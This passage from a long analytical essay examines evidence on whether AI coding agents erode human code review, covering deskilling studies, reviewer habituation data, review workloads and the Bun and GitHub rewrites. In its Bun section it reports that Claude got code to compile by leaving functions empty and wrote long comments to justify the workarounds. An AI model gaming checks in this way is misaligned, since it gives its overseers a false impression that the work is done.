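Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills* describes clinics in Poland that introduced an AI system to mark suspected adenomas on the screen. The doctors had each performed at least 2,000 examinations, and they had the system on some days but not on others. In the three months before it arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, a drop of about a fifth.

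The comparison covered 19 doctors and 1,443 examinations without AI. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, treats the result as a signal that needs confirming, because the study did not randomly assign patients or doctors. The patients and the season may have differed between the two periods. For example, if clinics tended to book higher-risk patients on days when the AI was available, the doctors would have found fewer adenomas on the other days without being any less skilled.

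Even if the drop is real, it may reflect a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill. The researchers who reported it suggest that doctors become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without the AI. Doctors who expect to have the AI back the next day may look less carefully, and this effect might disappear if the AI were removed permanently.

Yuichi Mori, one of those researchers, called for more studies. He also co-wrote *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The researchers found no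 significant loss.

This design is better for detecting lost skill because the AI was gone for the whole of the last period. But the trial was small, and its margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so it can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. The AI also made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much, unlike an engineer whose agent writes nearly all the code.

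Accountants provide a clearer case of forgetting. Scientific American reports a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila of a group who had used automated accounting software for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is skill decay in the strict sense, observed in a real workplace. But the software had been doing those tasks for them, so the natural parallel is an engineer who forgets how to write code. The study doesn't show whether an engineer who still reviews code every day would get worse at reviewing it.

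The strongest evidence against a simple decline in skill comes from a randomized trial of patent lawyers doing their normal work. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) describes the plan, which was to give some lawyers a specialized AI tool for their daily work and compare them with lawyers who didn't get it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarizes the results after three months. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had been using the tool did better on average than the comparison group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Three months may be too short for a loss to appear, and drafting patents isn't the same as reviewing code.

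In his own research, Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for habits that AI use would produce, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of these habits improved slightly less, by about 6% of the average gain. He found no significant slowdown among users who had reached elite contests that ban AI.

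One explanation is that strong programmers use AI to learn. Another, which Yao favors, is that the qualifying rounds removed those who had let AI do their practice. Both could be true. Senior engineers rarely face anything like a qualifying round once they are hired, so an employer could have some who learn from AI and some who let it do their practice, and be unable to tell them apart.

### What nobody has measured

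A direct answer would require a study of experienced engineers who already had the skill, relied on AI for months, and then judged code without AI. None of these studies meets all four conditions.

| Source | People tested | Already skilled? | Relied on the machine for months? | Tested without it? | Judged code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mostly junior engineers | Not in Trio | No | Yes | Partly |
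| Liu and colleagues | General public | In the basics | No | Yes | No |
| Scientific American | Polish endoscopists | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Experienced Norwegian endoscopists | Yes | Had it, but may not have relied on it | Yes | No |
| Scientific American | Accountants | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yao | Senior patent lawyers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Some studies of professional developers come close to answering this question, but they don't report whether the developers' skills declined. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed the same developers at one company for 28 months, from before most of them used AI until it wrote most of their code. The group and the time span suit the question, but the researchers tracked output and review work, not what the developers could do unaided. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity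 Assessment* (2026), Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues observed 22 developers at the software company SAP closely, even using sensor wristbands, but for only four days. Vella and Blincoe asked engineers about their skills, but their paper doesn't report the answers.

Engineers who stop writing code probably get worse at writing it, based on current evidence. It is unknown whether they also get worse at judging it, and the results from medicine and law point in different directions. The evidence is better for the narrower claim that people understand less of a program when an agent writes it for them. This loss of understanding may be the bigger threat to review over the next few years, because it can affect engineers whose skills are intact and begins with the first change that nobody reads properly.

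Researchers could adapt the planted-fault test described earlier by giving experienced engineers one set of changes now and another of equal difficulty a year later, both without AI. Some changes should come from the engineers' own system and some from one they have had time to study, to separate comprehension debt from lost skill. The researchers would also need a comparison group that kept writing code by hand. Aviation researchers have run broadly similar tests of pilots' manual flying. In software, engineers who still write code by hand are getting hard to find, and those in the comparison group may use AI anyway. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a limited chatbot partly because participants in such studies often use AI after agreeing not to.

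The first set of results is also getting harder to collect, because it is too late to get one from an engineer who has relied on agents since 2025. Companies whose engineers still write much of their code by hand could record a baseline now, which would take perhaps an afternoon per engineer.

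## Do reviewers look less carefully once they are used to AI-written code?

An engineer who has lost no skill can still approve the double charge by reading the change too quickly. Attention can slip within days, long before an engineer forgets how payments work. Researchers have looked for habituation, a decline in scrutiny with repeated exposure, in laboratory sessions and in the public records of several hundred reviewers. The public records show what reviewers clicked and wrote, but it is much harder to tell from them how carefully the reviewers read.

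### Why a reviewer might relax

Code from an agent tends to look finished, with sensible names, a consistent layout and a description that matches the change. A reviewer can often tell from a clumsy passage that a colleague was tired or confused, but an agent can make a serious mistake in tidy code.

Agents are also right much of the time, which can make careful reading feel like wasted effort. A careful reader will often find serious faults if one change in five has one, but may go weeks without finding any if the rate is one in fifty. One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

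The reviewer also has no human author to question. If a colleague can't explain why the shop should attempt a payment twice, the reviewer has a reason to worry, but an agent can produce a fluent explanation whether or not the code is right.

But reviewers can also become more suspicious when they believe no person wrote the code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners, with seven years' experience on average, as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as AI-generated. They varied the labels so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage without it. Participants looked longer at labeled passages, up to 60% longer where the code was complicated. One explained that when a person writes something odd, "there's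 probably a reason behind it", whereas odd code from an AI just looks strange.

The eye tracker showed no sign that participants used the extra time to read in more detail. Their eyes jumped just as far from one point to the next whether or not the code was labeled. People's accounts of their own attention were also unreliable. A test manager who trusted AI-written code said it got little attention unless there was time to spare, yet the tracker recorded more time on the labeled passages.

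An AI label doesn't seem to make reviewers less careful at first. But Khojah and colleagues' sessions lasted only an hour, and reviewers would need repeated exposure to get used to AI-written code. The researchers also planted faults in the files but did not score whether anyone found them.

### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes in public GitHub projects between January and July 2025. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews in total. In each one, they could approve the code, request changes, or only comment.

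The researchers split each person's reviews into an early half and a late half. Approvals made up 30.1% of the early reviews and 36.8% of the late ones. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change. The approval rates don't measure the share of changes that projects accepted, because a reviewer may comment on a change three times before approving it.

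Yu and colleagues also report a bigger rise, from 27.9% to 42.4%. They sorted all the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time and compared the first group with the last. The two results describe much the same trend, but this rise looks about twice as large because it compares only the two ends. The first five groups average about 29% and the last five about 37%, close to the figures for the early and late halves.

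Heavy reviewers could distort the pooled figures, because someone with 200 reviews counts as much as 20 people with ten each. The 52 people who did at least 50 reviews each account for at least 2,600 reviews, nearly a quarter of the total. The published description could mean that the researchers grouped reviews by each person's progress from first review to last, in which case these people have about the same weight in every group. It could also mean that they grouped reviews by how many the person had done so far, in which case the last group contains only heavy reviewers, since the median person did 17.

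A follow-up analysis of only the 173 people with at least 20 reviews found nearly the same rise, from 27.9% to 42.8%, so the larger figure mostly describes frequent reviewers. When each of the 400 people counts equally, approvals still rise from 30.5% to 36.6%. Frequent reviewers therefore didn't create the trend, but they may have made it steeper toward the end, so the rise of about six percentage points is the safer figure to quote.

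Reviewers also wrote less. Between the first and last of the ten groups, comments on particular lines fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%. The median wait for a pull request to be reviewed grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think that changes waited longer in a queue and that reviewers then spent less time inspecting them, which is plausible, although nobody timed the inspections.

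The researchers then checked whether reviewers had become more lenient about all code. In January 2025, 30.7% of reviews of agent-written changes were approvals, compared with 37.8% for human-written changes in the same projects. By June the human figure had dropped to 29.1%, about ten points below the agent figure, which reached 41.7% in July. General leniency can't explain why the approval rate rose for agent-written changes while it fell for human-written ones. But the two groups of reviewers only partly overlap, so the comparison doesn't track how the same person treated both kinds of code. Teams may also have started giving routine work to agents, which would have left people writing changes that were harder to approve.

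### Did the reviewers change, or did the agents?

The agents in the study may have improved during those seven months, as their makers released updates during 2025. Reviewers may have noticed and approved more because the code was better, which would be a sensible response.

Yu and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out but think habituation fits better. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that if trust had risen for good reasons, reviewers would have approved more code but inspected it just as closely.

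That argument relies on comments as a measure of how carefully reviewers inspect code, but comments mostly record what a reviewer objected to. For example, a reviewer might read 100 changes, 40 of them faulty, and catch half of the faulty ones. The reviewer would then object to 20 and approve 80. Some months later, the same reviewer might object to only ten in 100 and approve 90.

| | Faulty changes | Share caught | Objections | Approvals | Faulty changes approved |
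|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 | 50% | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Later, if the agent improved | 20 | 50% | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Later, if the reviewer stopped looking closely | 40 | 25% | 10 | 90 | 30 |

Approvals rise and objections fall by the same amount whether the agent improved or the reviewer relaxed. But the number of faulty changes that get through halves if the agent improved and rises by half if the reviewer relaxed. To tell which happened, researchers need to know how many of the changes were faulty, and the GitHub records don't contain that.

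The researchers tried in several ways to rule out the possibility that approval rose because the agents improved. The typical agent-written change did not get smaller, so approval probably didn't rise because the changes were easier to read. But a change can stay the same size and contain fewer mistakes. The researchers also estimated, for each reviewer, whether approval rose with experience or with the date, and found that experience mattered while the date hardly did. This is some evidence against the idea that better agents explain the rise, but a person's experience grows as the months pass, and a median of 17 reviews per person isn't much data for separating the two. Finally, among people who reviewed code from several agents, approval rose by roughly nine points for each of three agents, Copilot, Devin and Codex. Improvement in one product can't explain that, though improvement in several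 could.

The two explanations can both be true. If agents make fewer mistakes, a busy engineer has good reason to spend less time reviewing their changes and more on riskier work. Whether the engineer has cut back too far depends on how many faults remain.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined 10,104 comments by the same reviewers for possible signs of inattention, such as vaguer or more repetitive wording. It found no steady decline in variety of vocabulary, density of information, references to specific code, or requests for action. The average comment was also as long at the end as at the beginning, at about 17 and a half words.

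Reviewers commented less often, but their comments were about as specific as before. They may still have looked carefully at whatever caught their attention while letting more of the rest through, or there may have been less to object to. The follow-up could not distinguish between these explanations. It identifies defects found after merging as the cleanest test, but has no data on them. It did find that approval tended to change before the specificity of comments did, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A team that waited for its reviewers' comments to get worse would probably notice a problem late, if at all.

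### More agent-written changes now get a human review

Agarwal and colleagues also studied 2,860 public projects, where the trend seems to go the other way. In mid-2025, over half of the agent-written changes merged in these projects had received no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to roughly 12%, slightly below the share for human-written changes, which had stayed near 14%.

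Both trends can hold because Agarwal and colleagues counted how often anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues looked only at reviews that took place. The periods they studied also overlap by only a few months. More frequent but less careful reviews could even let slightly fewer faulty changes through. If 200 of every 1,000 agent-written changes are faulty, and people review half of the changes and catch 60% of the faults in them, 140 faulty changes get through. If people later review 88% of the changes but catch only 40% of the faults in them, about 130 get through.

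Reviewing a larger share of changes could also raise the approval rate by itself. Among projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agent-written changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of bug fixes. These projects seem to have skipped review mainly where they expected less harm. Once a project starts reviewing its routine changes, its reviewers see more easy cases and approve more often, even if they are just as attentive. This can explain at most part of the rise in approvals, because the records Yu and colleagues used end in July 2025, when many agent-written changes still went unreviewed.

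Half of the agent-written changes in the Carnegie Mellon data drew no review comments, compared with 38% of human-written ones. The median time from opening an agent-written change to merging it grew from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026, but a change may spend most of that time waiting. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds might reflect closer scrutiny or worse code.

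### Who counts as a second pair of eyes

It isn't obvious whether an engineer who reads a change they asked an agent to make is reviewing it independently. They are if the agent counts as the author, but if the agent is only a tool, the engineer is the author and nobody else has checked the work. In the averages across projects, switching between these interpretations reverses one of the main findings from the Carnegie Mellon data.

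| Who counts as independent | Agent-written changes with an independent reviewer | Human-written changes with an independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Only people other than the one who used the agent | 25.4% | 48.0% |
| The person who used the agent as well | 65.5% | 48.0% |

Neither definition quite fits the online shop case. The engineer who requested the retry did not write the dozen lines, so they may spot a mistake in them as readily as a colleague would. But they already think of the problem as a bank that fails to answer, so they are poorly placed to notice that the bank may still have taken the payment. A second person is probably much more useful for finding faults in the request itself.

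Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that in projects with both kinds of change, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written changes and 30.8% of the human-written ones. But about a quarter of the human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. A count of human comments therefore overstates how much evaluation agent-written code receives. It can also miss evaluation, because a maintainer who reads a change closely and merges it without commenting leaves the same record as one who merges it unread.

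### Approving what an agent does as it works

Agents also need supervision before there is a finished change to review. An agent may ask permission to run a command or open a file, and a bad command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others. Developers who review code carefully evidently don't always check an agent's actions as closely, and knowing about the risk may not be enough to keep them alert.

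In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny varies with trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the likely consequences, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. A tool that stops asking for approval because its user always clicks "yes" could therefore be responding to fatigue rather than a considered choice.

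Experienced users give agents more freedom, according to Anthropic's records of its coding agent, Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grows with experience. But experienced users also interrupt it in more of its turns, around 9% compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which carries Anthropic's account. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. If so, how often users approve individual steps is a poor measure of their attention. But users can only step in on problems they notice, and the records don't show how many they miss.

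### Watching people miss faults

In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) observed seven students and seven professionals for an hour each as they worked on their own projects and explained their thinking aloud. Two researchers judged whether each of 2,013 actions, such as editing a line or pasting in a suggestion, involved a cognitive bias, a habit of thought that leads people away from sound reasoning. They found bias in 56% of the actions that involved AI and about 44% of the others.

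The most common bias in work with AI was a preference for quick results. The second most common was a preference for the machine's suggestion over human judgment, a category that includes automation bias. One professional building a web page to display data did not want to deal with the page's code and pasted in ChatGPT's answer without reviewing it. When it failed, he did the same with another AI tool, and after seven minutes he had a version that ran without errors. This process would not have caught a fault that didn't produce an error.

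The percentages are somewhat uncertain because they depend on the researchers' judgment of what participants were thinking. Participants later undid or discarded 29.8% of the AI-related actions that the researchers called biased, compared with 29.5% of all AI-related actions. So the label hardly predicted whether participants would reverse an action, although this measure misses mistakes they didn't notice. Most participants were using chatbots to write code, which is different from reviewing an agent's finished change.

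The laboratory sessions in *Looks Fine to Me* come closer to review, and the researchers knew where the faults were. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks and an agent to write the code. The participants were 19 to 35 years old and mostly intermediate programmers, so they don't represent senior engineers. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a stated requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 of these defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

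In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond what the task required, but it was often the wrong kind. In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not expose the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

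Knowing what to test is partly a skill. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Some people who seem inattentive may therefore be checking carefully but in the wrong place. An engineer whose judgment had faded could likewise run the wrong checks and feel confident, and a record of their activity would not reveal the problem.

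Attention also seemed to matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at most, though it fits laboratory research on complacency. If the effect is real, it is a problem for reviewers of good agents, who may see dozens of sound changes between one obvious failure and the next.

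Participants also improved after seeing the results of their first three solutions, fixing 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they were better at recognizing a defect when they saw one. Practice with the tasks may account for some of the gain. Reviewers at work rarely get feedback this quickly.

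## Are there enough experienced reviewers for the code AI produces?

Coding agents have made changes much faster to produce, but people still read code at about the same speed. Even skilled, attentive reviewers can therefore run out of time.

### How much has the review load grown?

LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Kerner (2026) reported the results in November in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said that pull requests had grown in size. These increases multiply, so a team that gets 25% more pull requests, each 20% longer, has 50% more code to read.

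In the same survey, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer and benefits if companies believe people can't keep up, sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 38% said reviews had become slower and 25% said they had become faster.

In the survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but 58% said they understand its intent and not every detail. Understanding the intent isn't enough to catch the double charge in the invented online shop, because it's sensible to try again when the bank doesn't answer.

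Microsoft counted the pull requests in the main code of .NET, its platform for building applications, from May 2025 to March 2026. Its coding agent opened between 13 and 36 a month in the summer of 2025 and 196 in February 2026. Many of them dealt with work that had been waiting for someone with time to do it, and about a fifth of the reported problems that engineers gave the agent were more than two years old. Agents therefore create review work that would not otherwise have existed, as well as taking over changes that people would have written.

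One .NET engineer opened nine pull requests from a phone during a flight. He estimated that each needed at least 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, so in a few hours he had created roughly five to nine hours of reviewing, mostly for other people. A week later, three were still open, partly because reviewers hadn't reached them.

Reviewers also spend time on changes they don't accept. The .NET team closed 47 of the agent's pull requests without merging them for every 100 it merged, compared with 15 for pull requests from Microsoft's own engineers. Some of the agent's closed pull requests contained no code and took almost no time to judge, and others were useful because they showed that a change was a bad idea. Even so, the number of merged changes understates how much there was to review.

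In volunteer projects, the burden of review may fall on a few central people. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) examined what happened after the trial launch of GitHub Copilot, which at that time suggested code as a programmer typed. The number of pieces of code that core contributors submitted fell by about 30% relative to other contributors, partly because the others wrote more. The paper reports a fall of 42.9%, but this appears to be an arithmetic error, since the underlying estimate of −0.357 on a logarithmic scale corresponds to about 30%.

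Core contributors clearly wrote less code, but the evidence that they reviewed more is weaker. Their reviews rose by about 6% relative to other people's, a difference that could easily be chance. They also reviewed in about 5% more projects, which is less likely to be chance. It therefore isn't clear that reviewing took up the time they had spent writing. These results also come from a tool that completed lines of code, so they may not apply to agents, which can submit an entire change.

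Complaints about review work have become easy to find. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analyzed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers, or five each, which would take two and a half to five hours to read at the .NET engineer's pace. Another reviewer described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code."

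The posts can't show how common these experiences are, because the researchers searched for "AI slop", a phrase people use when they are unhappy. But the posts do help explain why the problem persists. Baltes and colleagues compare it to a tragedy of the commons, in which people each gain by using a shared resource but together exhaust it. The person who submits AI-written code saves time, and somebody else has to check it.

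### Could engineers spend the time they save on reviewing?

Engineers who write less code have more time to review it. Suppose an engineer used to write for four hours a day and review for one. If agents take over the writing and half of the saved time goes to review, the engineer now reviews for three hours a day. That is enough time to review three times as much code, so a 25% or even 50% increase in code shouldn't overwhelm a team that shifts its time this way, but a tenfold increase would.

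The total review work across the industry can also look manageable. GitHub says in *Copilot*, a post about the product, that Copilot contributes 1.2 million pull requests a month and has more than 20 million users. Reviewing each pull request for half an hour would take 600,000 hours a month, or less than two minutes per user.

But one reviewer can't simply replace another. Most of those 20 million people have never seen the online shop's payment code, and many are beginners. If only two engineers understand how the shop deals with its bank, an agent that produces 40 payment changes a week can overload them while hundreds of their colleagues have time to spare. In the LeadDev survey, only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far a change's effects could spread. The shortage is probably more of people who know a particular system than of people who can read code.

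### Teams that no longer read everything

Some teams now produce far more code than they could read. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a Microsoft team of nine engineers who merged 1,211 pull requests on October 21, 2026. That is about 135 per engineer, which would leave about three and a half minutes to read each one in an eight-hour day without breaks.

Automated checks and AI reviewers examined every change, while the team's engineers concentrated on risky changes, effects on the running product, and cases where the checks or reviewers disagreed. If each review takes half an hour, nine people can review 144 changes in a day, or 12% of that day's total. Safety depends on whether the dangerous changes are in that 12%. Identifying those changes is hard, and 68% of LeadDev's respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.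 The double charge took only a dozen lines, so a team that selected changes by size would probably miss it. Sending every payment change to an expert would at least ensure that the right person looked at it.

OpenAI describes a similar project that began with an empty code repository. Over five months, three engineers directing the company's coding agent merged about 1,500 pull requests and ended up with about a million lines of code.

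A speed of 400 lines an hour is reasonable for illustrating how long it takes to read that much. One of the nine changes from the .NET engineer's flight added 306 lines, and reviewing it in 30 to 60 minutes would mean reading about 300 to 600 lines an hour. Nobody timed these reviews, though, and a difficult passage can take far longer than a simple one. The table also gives the result for someone who reads five times as fast, at less than two seconds a line.

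| Code to read once | Lines | Working weeks at 400 lines an hour | Working weeks at 2,000 lines an hour | Time the project took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, the old version | 535,496 | 33 | 7 | 11 days |
| Bun, lines added by the rewrite | 1,009,272 | 63 | 13 | 11 days |
| GitHub's rewrite | 800,000 | 50 | 10 | 14.5 weeks |
| OpenAI's project | 1,000,000 | 63 | 13 | 5 months |

At 400 lines an hour, OpenAI's three engineers would each have needed nearly every working hour for five months to read their million lines, which would have left them almost no time to direct the agents.

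### What checked the Bun rewrite?

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. He describes the process in detail in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he was testing his employer's product, but he is unusually open about what went wrong.

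People usually quote a figure of about 535,000 lines, which is the size of the old program without comments. Reading that many lines once, at 400 lines an hour, would take about 1,340 hours. The change that Sumner merged added just over a million lines. To read them all in 11 eight-hour days, he would have had to read more than three lines a second.

Most of the checking came from existing tests. Bun's tests are written in a third language, so they could run on the new version unchanged. On one operating system, about 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the rewrite only after every test passed on all the platforms Bun supports, and he confirmed that the tests were running and not being skipped.

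Claude also reviewed its own work. After one copy of the model wrote a piece of code, at least two others looked for reasons why it was wrong. In one example, a reviewing copy saw only the changed lines and none of the reasoning behind them. It found that the program would release the same memory twice, which can cause a crash. The code had looked plausible and had got past the compiler, the tool that turns code into a program.

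Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching this process. He read a lot of the old and new code side by side and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching the differences. At one point Claude got parts of the program to compile by leaving functions empty, and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. Sumner's judgment as an experienced engineer still mattered, but he applied it to the method and to a sample of the code.

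By July, the team knew of 19 things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and had fixed them all. The new version also fixed 128 old bugs. Nineteen is a small number for a change this large, although there could be more that nobody has noticed.

A full reading of the code might have caught at least one of the 19. Bun keeps a list of long filenames. The old version had room for about 8.4 million of them, but the new one had room for only 270,272, and some real projects ran out. Claude had used a temporary number and never replaced it, even though a comment beside it marked it as a placeholder. An engineer who read that line would have had a good chance of noticing the problem, but the code was about a million lines long.

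### What checked GitHub's rewrite?

GitHub moved more slowly when it rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent. Stephen Toub, who led the work, describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026). Agents wrote most of the new code, which came to more than 800,000 lines. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the rewrite took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review.

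The team replaced one component at a time. It ran the existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program, on the replacement code throughout (Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). The company also kept releasing the product, 135 times in all according to Engineer's Codex (2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). A fault in one component could therefore show up in use before the team had replaced the rest, whereas Bun switched all at once.

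Four people reading full time at 400 lines an hour could have covered everything in those 14.5 weeks. Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all 800,000 lines. Toub estimates that he put in about three weeks himself. At that rate, he could have read about 48,000 lines, or 6%, if he had done nothing else.

Both projects had a big advantage over ordinary work, because the old program already defined what the new one should do. Engineers could run the same test on both and compare the results. Engineer's Codex notes that this method is imperfect, because agents miss behavior that the old system never made explicit. The online shop doesn't have this advantage, because there is no earlier version of its retry to compare with.

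A translation can also preserve people's understanding of the program. Sumner had Claude follow the old code's structure closely, and he thinks anyone who understood the Zig version can understand the Rust one. When agents write a new product from scratch, there is no earlier version that people already understand. The rewrites are good evidence that a few experts can safely take on a huge volume of code when they can check it against an independent standard. They are much weaker evidence about new features, which often have no such standard.

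### Where will the next senior engineers come from?

Companies could respond to a shortage of reviewers by training more, but AI may reduce the number of people in training. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying the company was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before." Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, but Claude now does much of that work.

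Clark was describing one unusual company that can attract almost anyone it wants. Other employers may be hiring fewer beginners for reasons mostly unrelated to AI, such as high interest rates, overhiring during the pandemic, or moving work to cheaper countries. A fall in junior vacancies alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Better evidence would come from comparing similar companies that adopted AI at different times, to see whether junior hiring fell after each adopted it.

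If AI does reduce junior hiring, the effect on review will take years to appear. Suppose a company has 100 senior engineers, loses 10% of them each year, and replaces them by promoting ten people it hired as juniors eight years earlier. If it now halves its junior hiring, it will still have 100 senior engineers in eight years. After that it can promote only five a year, and the number of senior engineers will fall toward 50. The company could hire experienced people from its competitors, but that only moves the shortage to them.

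During the first eight years, the company may find review easier. Senior engineers spend time teaching juniors and correcting their code, so having fewer juniors leaves them more time to review the agents' changes. A manager would see this benefit at once but might leave before the shortage of experienced reviewers began.

Juniors who do get hired may also learn less. *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a study by researchers at the University of New South Wales. They gave computer science students three beginners' programming tasks and either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The final analysis covered 55 students.

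| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Knowledge test immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Knowledge test two days later | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code that students felt was theirs | 45% | 81% |

Both groups forgot very little between the two tests, although Stokel-Walker describes the ChatGPT group as retaining far less. The students with ChatGPT already scored lower on the first day, so they seem to have learned less to begin with. Shen and Tamkin found a similar gap among mostly junior engineers. Both experiments were short, and neither shows what happens to someone who works with AI for years and has to deal with the failures.

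The results suggest that juniors will become harder to assess. Senior engineers used to learn a lot about a beginner from the beginner's code. In this study, the group that wrote better code knew less, so a manager who promoted people based on their pull requests could easily choose reviewers who don't know enough to review code.

Adrian Harwood, who heads research software engineering at the University of Manchester, makes sure no junior engineer works on a project alone. Senior engineers review the juniors' pull requests, including AI-written code, and point out problems the juniors are too inexperienced to see. This is a sensible way to train reviewers, but it depends on senior engineers having time to explain what they see. A senior engineer who already spends five hours a day on agents' changes will find it hard to do this well.

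## Can AI reviewers, tests and proofs do the checking instead?

If machines can check software well enough, it matters much less whether senior engineers keep their judgment. Premise 6 of the argument, that nothing else catches what the experts let through, would be false. Many teams already act as if it is false. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub figures showing that its Copilot reviewer has run more than 60 million reviews and that more than one in five reviews on the site involves an agent.

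### The case for dropping human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can already do everything people want from review, including finding defects, enforcing standards and spreading knowledge, faster and more cheaply than people can. An agent can read the whole program, its tests and the history of every function a change touches, and it is equally thorough at any hour. Monperrus thinks the worst arrangement is the common one, in which agents write the code and a person must approve it. Reviewers can't examine that much code, so they approve whatever looks right and passes the tests, and their review delays the work without providing real assurance.

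Few of the review comments that Bacchelli and Bird classified concerned defects, which strengthens the case for automated checking because a weak check is easier to replace. Monperrus's proposal is also less extreme than its title, since it would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code.

The evidence for this argument is weaker than its logic. Monperrus points out that the share of reported problems in public Python projects that agents could fix rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But reviewers have to notice problems that nobody has reported, which is a different task. Monperrus accepts that nobody had properly compared agents with human reviewers on changes with known faults.

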